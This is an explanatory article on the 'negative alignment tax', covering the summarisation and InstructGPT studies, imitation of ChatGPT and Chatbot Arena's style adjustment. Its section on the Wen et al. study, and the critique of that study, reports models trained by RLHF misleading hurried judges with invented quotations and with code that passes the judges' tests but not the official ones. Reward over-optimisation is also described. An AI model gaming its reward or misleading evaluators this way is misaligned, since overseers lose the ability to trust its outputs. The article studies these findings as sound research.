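# Negative alignment tax: when alignment training makes language models perform better

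## What a negative alignment tax is and how it is measured

An alignment tax is the performance an AI model loses when its developers train it to do what users want, tell the truth and avoid harm. The tax is negative when the aligned model does better than the model it is compared with. This is also called an alignment bonus.

The earliest use of "alignment tax" cited in Wiktionary's entry is a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term is often used broadly. The forum wiki entry *Alignment Tax* includes developer time, computation and lost performance, and its scale runs from "No Tax" to "Max Tax", where an aligned system would be useless. The scale has no negative values, but a 2024 essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, argued that alignment has improved the performance of real models.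 *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separated lost performance from development costs and delays before release. This section covers only the performance tax, because alignment always adds some development cost and delay but can either raise or lower performance.

### From base model to assistant

To make an assistant, developers first pretrain a network on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next piece of text from what came before. The resulting base model has absorbed many facts and skills, but nothing in its training favours answering a question over continuing the text in another way. For example, more quiz questions would be a plausible continuation of "What is the capital of Peru?" All training after pretraining is called post-training. Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to make the model follow its user's intent,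 tell the truth and avoid harm.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method that starts from OpenAI's base model GPT-3. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such examples.

Next, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team trained a second network to predict their choices. This preference model, or reward model, gives each response a score, r. The predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so if A scores one point higher, the probability is about 73%.

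The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes responses to new prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards responses that score well. The preference model is only an approximation of human judgment, though, and a model that trains hard enough against it can find responses with high scores that people would not like. So Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. For a prompt x and a response y, training pushes up the quantity

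r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the model in training, π_SFT(y | x) is its probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the response's probability has not changed, and about 2.3β if the response has become ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model.

Current pipelines have more stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added a "midtraining" stage of higher-quality text before SFT. They replaced RLHF with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate preference model. The paper also lists methods now common at leading companies that the experiment left out, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can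 check. The basic outline is unchanged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by post-training that aims at the values in the company's constitution, with crowd workers choosing between responses.

The extra stages of post-training make an alignment tax harder to measure. If a model is better at mathematics after post-training, the improvement may come from training on mathematics rather than from alignment training.

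### The definition and its sign

Let P be a model's score on some stated measure, such as the percentage of exam questions it answers correctly. Then

T = P(comparison model) − P(aligned model)

A positive T is a loss from alignment and a negative T is a gain. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax by the same subtraction, with the pretrained model as the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for a loss. After RLHF, their models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text back into the last stage of RLHF removed most of the loss. There is a separate dispute about which measures should count, and in particular whether truthfulness, harmlessness and ease of use are capabilities.

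Leike suggested a different unit, the extra computation the aligned model needs to regain its old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A negative tax is the extra computation the comparison model would need to match the aligned model's score.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) criticizes researchers' informal use of the term and proposes a geometric definition. It treats safety and capability as directions in the space of a model's internal activity, and defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions, a number between 0 and 1. Squaring removes the sign, so unlike the plain difference in scores, which is a cruder measure, the rate can't distinguish a gain in capability from a loss. A safety direction gets a rate of 1 whether it points the same way as a capability or the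 opposite way. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but when the two directions coincide, Young's own equation has safety and capability rising together by equal amounts. Young also includes a "negative tax" case, in which improving a capability improves safety, whereas the usual claim is that alignment training improves capability.

### Four models to compare with

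The formula does not specify which model to compare against, and that choice can change the result. In an invented example, an aligned model scores 56% on a science exam.

| Comparison model (invented figures) | Its score | T, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, asked plainly | 40% | −16 |
| Base model, with a good prompt | 55% | −1 |
| Helpful-only model | 57% | +1 |

The same aligned model can show a large bonus, almost no effect or a small tax on the same exam. All three figures are correct because they measure different things.

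Asking the base model plainly, with only the question in the prompt, is called a zero-shot test. A few-shot test puts a few solved questions before the real one, so that the base model can continue the pattern. A single study may use both. Tice and colleagues, for example, used no examples for a broad knowledge test, ten for grade-school mathematics and 25 for easy science questions. Zero-shot tests put base models at a disadvantage, because a base model may have learned the answer but still fail to give it in a form that the grader accepts. In the invented example, giving the base model a good prompt removes 15 points of the 16-point gap.

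Something similar, if less extreme, happened with GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported win rates, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's output to another's. A win rate of 50% is a draw, so anything higher for the aligned model is a negative tax on that measure. Judges preferred their largest aligned model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. That prompt came from a small contest in which two of the authors each spent an hour looking for good ones. A longer search might have narrowed the gap further, because a base model's performance with any particular prompt is only a lower bound on what it can do.

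A helpful-only model has the same helpfulness post-training as the final model but no harmlessness training. Comparing the two isolates the performance lost to harmlessness training, which is one point in the invented example. The right baseline depends on what "alignment" covers. Ouyang and colleagues count following instructions as part of it, so by their definition the helpful-only model is already partly aligned and the base model is the natural baseline. Someone concerned mainly with refusals and safeguards will want the helpful-only model instead, but outsiders can seldom make that comparison. Anthropic keeps a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5, but the results in its system card come from the final model with safeguards unless otherwise noted.

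The remaining option is a compute-matched baseline, a model that starts from the same point and trains for the same amount of computation, but without the alignment material. Comparing against this baseline helps avoid crediting alignment with gains that any further training would have brought.

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters. They continued training several Qwen3 base models on a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts, each with reasoning about the user's intent, the relevant facts and the likely consequences. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on seven general benchmarks rose from 70.3 to 77.1, so T was −6.8. They then gave both versions supervised fine-tuning. When the plain base model learned from reasoning it had written itself, it scored 73.6, against 78.1 for the safety-trained version, so T was −4.5. When it learned from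 reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 78.3 and T was +0.2. Each benchmark had at most 300 questions, so a gap of 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful.

The closest they came to a compute-matched test was with the 4-billion-parameter model, where they held the amount of training data fixed and varied only the share of harmful prompts. The base model averages about 48 across three tests of mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge. Training with no harmful prompts raised the average to 80.2, and training with a quarter of them raised it to 81.6. T is therefore about −33 against the base model, but only −1.4 against the model that had the same quantity of training and no safety data, a difference that could easily be chance on 900 questions. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from training unrelated to refusing harmful requests. Training on harmful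 prompts alone gave an average of 45.0, a tax of 35 points against the model trained without them, and the resulting model refused 88% of the harmless requests in a separate test.

The base model's score of 48 may understate its ability. On grade-school mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter base model scored 52.7%, while a model from the same family less than half its size scored 67.3%. The larger model was probably worse at giving answers in the expected format, not at arithmetic. If so, part of the 33-point difference comes from formatting.

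Tice and colleagues came close to a matched comparison for pretraining and found a positive tax, meaning lower performance. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them all identical post-training. For some of the models, about 1% of the pretraining data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. These models averaged 45% to 47% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49% without the documents, a tax of two to four points. The team could not afford to repeat the runs, so some of the difference may be noise.

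Published figures do not always make clear which model the training started from. Sun and colleagues define the tax against a pretrained model, but their experiments begin with "Instruct" versions of Qwen and Llama, which have already been through post-training. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) explicitly reserves "alignment tax" for abilities that a model forgets in its first round of alignment, and treats later rounds as a trade-off between alignment goals. Taxes from first and second rounds are different quantities, so averaging them would make little sense.

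### New ability or easier access

T may be lower because post-training taught the model something new, or because it made the model show more reliably what it had already learned in pretraining. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, repeated sampling or light training. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to let the base model try many times.

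The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. In practice the success rate is unknown, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which tested models on programming problems, estimated pass@k from n samples per problem. It counted the c samples that passed the tests and calculated the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

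Because of the averaging, the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. In another invented example, an aligned model always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest, while its base model solves each problem on one try in five. With a single try per problem, the aligned model scores 50% and the base model 20%, so T is −30. With ten tries, the aligned model still scores 50%, but the base model scores 89%, so T is +39. The aligned model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but its training has not enabled it to solve any problem that the base model couldn't.

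Anyone claiming a negative alignment tax has to answer two questions. The first is whether the model gained a new ability or easier access to an old one. Comparisons with a well-prompted base model and pass@k scores both help show which. The second is whether the alignment part of the training caused the gain. A comparison with the base model alone cannot settle this, because it also includes the effects of all other post-training. Isolating the effect of harmlessness training requires a comparison with a helpful-only model. Isolating the effect of all the alignment material requires a baseline trained without it, using the same amount of compute.

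## Small models trained on human feedback and preferred to much larger ones

Much of the early evidence for a negative alignment tax comes from two OpenAI experiments in which people preferred the writing of a small model trained on human feedback to that of a far larger model. The first, in 2020, covered only summarising, while the second, in 2022, covered nearly everything that OpenAI's customers were asking its models to do. OpenAI soon made the models from the second experiment its default for developers.

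### Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) identifies two problems with fine-tuning a model to imitate human summaries. The training objective doesn't separate serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from minor departures from the human text, such as picking a different synonym. The model also learns to imitate the bad summaries in its training data. Training on people's judgments of quality might avoid both problems.

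The data came from Reddit, where people who write long posts often add a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The team cut about 3 million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

The team then compared three kinds of model, all built on GPT-3-style networks. Base models got a prompt filled with as many sample posts and good summaries as would fit. Supervised models, with up to 13 billion parameters, learned to predict summaries written by Reddit users. The feedback models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, began as supervised models and then went through RLHF, with the same kind of penalty for drifting that InstructGPT later used.

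Contractors provided the feedback by comparing 64,832 pairs of summaries. Before seeing the post, a contractor wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once one knows the story. The researchers took this care because, in earlier work, contractors had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time they trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On a subset of the comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

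Judges compared each model's summary with the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summary 61% of the time, and that of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. The two models were not compared directly with each other, but the gap is large. It makes sense because the supervised models learned to imitate Reddit users' summaries. Judges would prefer a perfect imitator only 50% of the time, so extra size mostly brings a supervised model closer to a standard that the small feedback model had already passed.

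The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did even better, at roughly 70%. Contractors rating summaries on a seven-point scale gave full marks to 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of the human summaries. The biggest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary included.

Better coverage raises an obvious suspicion, because a longer summary has room for more. The feedback models had in fact learned to write towards the upper end of the allowed length. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, with the identities of the two models and the ratio of the summaries' lengths as inputs. In symbols, the log-odds that a judge prefers A's summary to B's are

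q_A − q_B + c · log(L_A / L_B)

where q_A and q_B stand for the quality of the two models, L_A and L_B are the lengths of their summaries, and c measures how much judges favour length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of the preference for summaries of the same length. The feedback models' win rates against the human summaries fell by about five points, which left the larger one at about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models with 6.7 billion parameters.

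Most of that gap remained after the correction for length. But the regression removes only the average effect of length, and judges may have other stylistic biases, which later research examined more closely. The preference model was also biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other human judges preferred the improved version about three-quarters of the time, while the preference model scored it higher about two-thirds of the time.

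The models' performance on news articles is some evidence that they had learned more than how to summarize Reddit posts. The small feedback model had no training on news, but its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles averaged 4.86 out of 7 for overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, also trained only on Reddit, averaged 4.41. The larger feedback model averaged 5.25, close to the 5.40 of a same-sized model fine-tuned on news, although the feedback model's summaries were little more than half as long.

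These scores need careful interpretation, though, because the judges gave 6.23 to the article's first three sentences used as a summary, which was higher than the score for any model or for the human-written summaries (5.54). The researchers investigated and mostly agreed with the judges. The human summaries were highlights from the news sites, and they often left out a key point or included information that wasn't in the article.

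A more serious gap in the evidence is that the experiment had no control for the labor spent on feedback. Collecting the feedback took thousands of hours of contractors' time, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. In a fair test, contractors would have spent the same hours writing excellent summaries, and a supervised model would have been fine-tuned on them. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged the gap and said they could not afford that test. Reinforcement learning for the larger model also took about 320 GPU-days on top of the supervised training. The experiment therefore shows that feedback training beat a tenfold increase in model size, but not that it would beat using the same resources to produce better examples.

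### Optimising too hard

Training on feedback improved the models only up to a point. In a separate test, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of their preference model, weakening the drift penalty step by step. Human judges liked the summaries more after light training, but with heavier training the preference model's predictions stopped matching the judges' actual preferences. Eventually the two were negatively correlated, with worse summaries getting higher predicted scores.

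The KL divergence, which is the average log ratio in the drift penalty over the model's own outputs, measures how far a model has drifted. It was 18 and 14 for the final feedback models. The paper's appendix has samples from a model that reached 250. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, that model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", continued with strings of question marks and swearing, and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of quite different posts used nearly the same phrases. They still conveyed the rough gist but were unpleasant to read.

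The same method can thus produce a negative or a positive tax, depending on how strongly the developer optimizes for the preference model's score. That score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, so developers need new human judgments to tell when to stop.

### InstructGPT, 2022

Summarising is a narrow task with a fairly clear standard of success. To train the InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to a much wider range of requests, using prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models.

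They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. A screening test checked how well candidates recognised sensitive content, how often their rankings matched the researchers', and how well they wrote responses to delicate prompts. The training used three sets of prompts:

| Stage | Prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | written responses |
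| Preference model | about 33,000 | rankings of responses |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing; the preference model scored the responses |

Contractors also wrote most of the prompts in the supervised set, because few customers were giving GPT-3 plain instructions when the project began. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the preference model and all of those for reinforcement learning. Almost half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing, such as stories, advertisements and emails.

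The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all with GPT-3's architecture. They used a single preference model with 6 billion parameters to train all three, so the smallest InstructGPT learned from a model more than four times its size, though it ran without that model after training.

Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. As in the summarisation study, the main comparison across sizes used a common baseline, here the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The win rates given earlier, 85 ± 3% against plain GPT-3 and 71 ± 4% against GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, come from comparing the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT directly with GPT-3 of the same size.

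In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked both large models, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, about a child who ends up in one of the stories of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and an imaginary friend who makes time travel possible. InstructGPT wrote the story about the frog. GPT-3's reply was fluent French and a plausible continuation of the prompt, but useless to anyone who wanted a story. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed in this way.

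### What the few-shot comparison shows

If GPT-3 loses partly because it doesn't treat a request as a request, a prompt that makes the situation clear should help. With such a prompt, the feedback-trained model's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71%. Under the formula that turns preference scores into probabilities, those win rates correspond to score differences of about 1.73 and 0.90 points. By this rough measure, the prompt closed nearly half of the gap.

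On these figures, training can be credited with at most the other half, because the prompt came from a short contest with only four entries, and a longer search might have found a better one. The researchers chose the winner by its score from InstructGPT's own preference model, which was a reasonable way to give GPT-3 its best chance with these judges.

Ouyang and colleagues found a clear ranking from worst to best: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prompt, the SFT model trained on examples, and the models further trained with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with the SFT model of the same size, so learning from preferences added a good deal to what the model had learned from imitating good responses.

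OpenAI suggested in its announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. Its reasoning was that training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, which leaves little room for teaching new skills.

| Training run (175 billion parameters) | Computation, petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
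|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| InstructGPT | 60 | 1.6% |

This makes elicitation the likelier explanation but doesn't prove it, because a small amount of training can still teach a model something. The answers that the contractors preferred also took only around a hundredth as much computation to produce as the larger model's, because the computation needed for each word grows roughly in line with a model's size. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI would get more for its money by aligning existing models than by training larger ones, at least for the kinds of request its customers were making.

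### Made-up facts

A judge can prefer an answer for good or bad reasons, so the contractors also recorded specific faults. The most informative was adding information that wasn't in the source during closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document or answering questions about it, where the model should use only the text it is given. InstructGPT models did this in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The contractors also found that InstructGPT attempted the right task more often and was better at obeying explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs.

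A reader can check an invented detail against the source text, so this result depends less on taste than the overall preference does. But the rates of 21% and 41% pool all three model sizes, so they don't by themselves show that the smallest InstructGPT invented less than the largest GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

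### Was it just more training on instructions?

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on other instructions would have the same effect. They fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 version 79 ± 4% of the time. Both versions were better than plain GPT-3 and about as good as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, but worse than the SFT model.

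The researchers attributed the difference to the content of the training examples. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The number of examples can't explain the difference, because the SFT model was trained on roughly 13,000 examples 16 times each, or about 200,000 in all, while the selected FLAN and T0 versions were each trained on 896,000.

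This comparison shows that InstructGPT's advantage came from training on the requests people really make and the answers they like, which is close to what Ouyang and colleagues meant by alignment. But InstructGPT had also trained on the same kind of prompt that the test used, and its rivals had not. The FLAN version might well have won on a test made of classification tasks.

### How fair was the contest?

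The prompts also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because people had written them for the Playground's instruction-following models. So the researchers ran a second test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself. Many of these set up a pattern for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off after the second entry. The results barely changed, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This is probably the paper's best evidence that InstructGPT was not preferred just because the original prompts were unsuited to GPT-3.

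The preference for InstructGPT seems to have depended little on the individual tastes of the 40 contractors who helped train it. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The team also split the original contractors into five groups and trained preference models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of people in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. However, everyone came from the same two companies, and the contractors were mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia. They also had to guess the intentions of customers they had never met.

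A smaller evaluation also found InstructGPT clearly better than GPT-3, though clearly worse than human writers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), human judges compared summaries by several models with summaries by people. They preferred InstructGPT's summaries to the human ones 35.0 ± 4.8% of the time, and GPT-3's 19.0 ± 3.9% of the time.

A harder problem is deciding what the preference score measures. Ouyang and colleagues introduced it as their main test of how well aligned the models were. If the score measures alignment, it is hardly surprising that a model trained to give these judges what they wanted did so better than a model without that training. The strength of the effect is surprising, though, because so little training outweighed a hundredfold difference in model size.

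The result is also little evidence of how much performance models lose when they are trained to refuse harmful requests. The contractors who produced the training data put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers left refusals for later work. InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. In this respect it resembles a helpful-only model, and its negative alignment tax comes mainly from following instructions better.

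### Losses on benchmarks

The drops in public test scores in the same paper varied widely. The scores below are for models that were given a few worked examples first. All run from 0 to 100, but they use different measures, so they can only be compared within a row.

| Test | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B, without pretraining text | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
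| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

With reinforcement learning alone, the alignment tax on SQuAD was nearly 18 points. Mixing pretraining text into that stage removed the loss on SQuAD, turned the loss on HellaSwag into a gain and reduced the other two, with little effect on the contractors' preferences. It helped less when the models saw no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, while InstructGPT scored 15.2 even with the pretraining text. In tests on the smallest model, strengthening the drift penalty instead did not recover the losses, even at 100 times its usual strength.

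So one study found a negative tax on preference and a positive tax on several benchmarks for the same models. As the last column of the table shows, the small model whose answers people preferred to GPT-3's was far behind GPT-3 on every test, by 23 points on HellaSwag. Its scores had hardly changed from those of its base model, which got 55.0 on HellaSwag and 58.9 on SQuAD. Alignment training had made the small model use its modest abilities on the task the user had in mind, without giving it the knowledge or reading ability of a large one. For the everyday requests in this sample, the judges cared more about getting help with the intended task than about those greater abilities.

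The preferred models also made mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also said that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspected that such hedging came from their instructions to contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

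By January 2022, after more than a year of testing with customers, OpenAI had made InstructGPT models the default in its programming interface. It described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. The company also said that a positive alignment tax, where alignment makes models worse at tasks people care about, would make developers less likely to adopt alignment techniques.

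### Comparisons since then

The comparison between a small assistant and a large base model matters much less in practice now that developers post-train almost every model they release. People more often compare two post-trained models, and a difference between them may come from the pretraining data, the post-training or the size.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison between a small post-trained model and a much larger base model, based on expert grades rather than preferences. It tested 17 models, only two of them base models, on questions about language and literature. One question asks for a linguistic analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous". Six of the experts who had written model answers for the benchmark graded the responses. On the 222 questions used for the main comparisons, Ministral 3 14B Instruct,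 a post-trained model with 14 billion parameters, earned 34.9% of the available marks, while DeepSeek V3 Base, with 671 billion parameters, earned 2.7%. DeepSeek uses only some of its parameters at a time, so the 48-to-1 ratio in size overstates the difference in computation.

This gap is much wider than the one contractors found between InstructGPT and GPT-3, probably in part because of the set-up. The prompts and output limits differed between base and post-trained models, and the base models saw no worked examples, whereas a few-shot prompt had closed nearly half of GPT-3's gap. Foster and colleagues suggest that post-training makes linguistic knowledge accessible, and also that it adds skills piece by piece. A base model's score of 2.7% without examples is compatible with either explanation.

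In their results, the small Ministral model lost its lead over DeepSeek V3 when DeepSeek was post-trained too. The post-trained DeepSeek V3 scored 40.5%, about six points higher. But Gemma 4 31B, a post-trained model with less than a twentieth of DeepSeek's parameters, scored 51.1%.

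## When people prefer the answers but the answers are no better

The experiments with summaries and InstructGPT measured success mainly by what people preferred. If judges can't easily tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training on their approval can raise approval without improving correctness. The tax would then be negative on win rate but zero or positive on accuracy, and a developer who looked only at win rates would overestimate the improvement.

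### Copying ChatGPT's style

By early 2023 several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and many concluded that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

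The copies did no better than their own base models on any of the benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, programming and factual questions. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, they did worse:

| Further training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

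ChatGPT scored 31. The last row shows that imitation can improve a narrow skill when the training data contains many examples of it. The broad mix taught mostly style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81%. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong throughout.

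This experiment is evidence more about judges than about RLHF, because the copies learned by imitation and were never trained on anyone's approval. The copies did improve on their base models, staying on task far more often, but the crowd workers were wrong to think they were about as good as ChatGPT.

### Judges short of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested feedback training on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle. Both tasks have answer keys, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

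For the story questions, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against two preference models. The general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The task-specific one learned from people's judgments of arguments about the stories. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

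The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Judges' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
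| Stories, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The trained story model backed wrong choices with invented quotations and statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests. In one case, its program passed every test a judge had written but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose, and the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers increased much less.

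Researchers often cite this result as a natural example of RLHF going wrong, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) describes serious problems in the code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to fit a limit of 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The preference models were never given the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the preference models could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded.

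Chandna and colleagues reran the general version with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was probably the main reason the original showed no improvement. The 49% starting point was no better than guessing between two options, which left a lot of room for improvement, but training on a general preference model did make answers more accurate in this case.

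Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the task-specific version. In programming, the cuts affected only about a third of the prompts, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a posting of the same critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that cutting long inputs is common outside the richest companies and that hiding the story from the preference model imitates real judges who have no time to read it.

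The reply is partly right, but it only limits how widely the finding applies. If the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, training will make the model more persuasive but no more accurate. How much this happens in ordinary RLHF depends on how often the people giving feedback can check the answers.

### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Judges who can't check an answer may go by its appearance. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that preference models favour longer answers and ones with lists, bold text, links and emojis. It also found that biased examples can produce a strong bias even when they make up less than 1% of the training data. Developers also have a reason to exploit these preferences. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 model it had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in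 Willison, 2025).

In August 2024 Chatbot Arena introduced a correction like the one in the 2020 summarisation study, but covering formatting as well as length, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. If β is a model's strength, the log-odds that A's answer beats B's are

β_A − β_B + Σ γ_k z_k, where z_k = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Here f counts feature k in each answer, where the features are tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal (z = 0.02 for the longer one), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (z = 0.33). The regression estimates the weights γ and the model strengths β from the same votes, and the site ranks the models by β.

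According to the weights reprinted in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an answer one standard deviation longer had about 28% better odds of winning, while each kind of formatting added only 2% or 3%. After the adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The site has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

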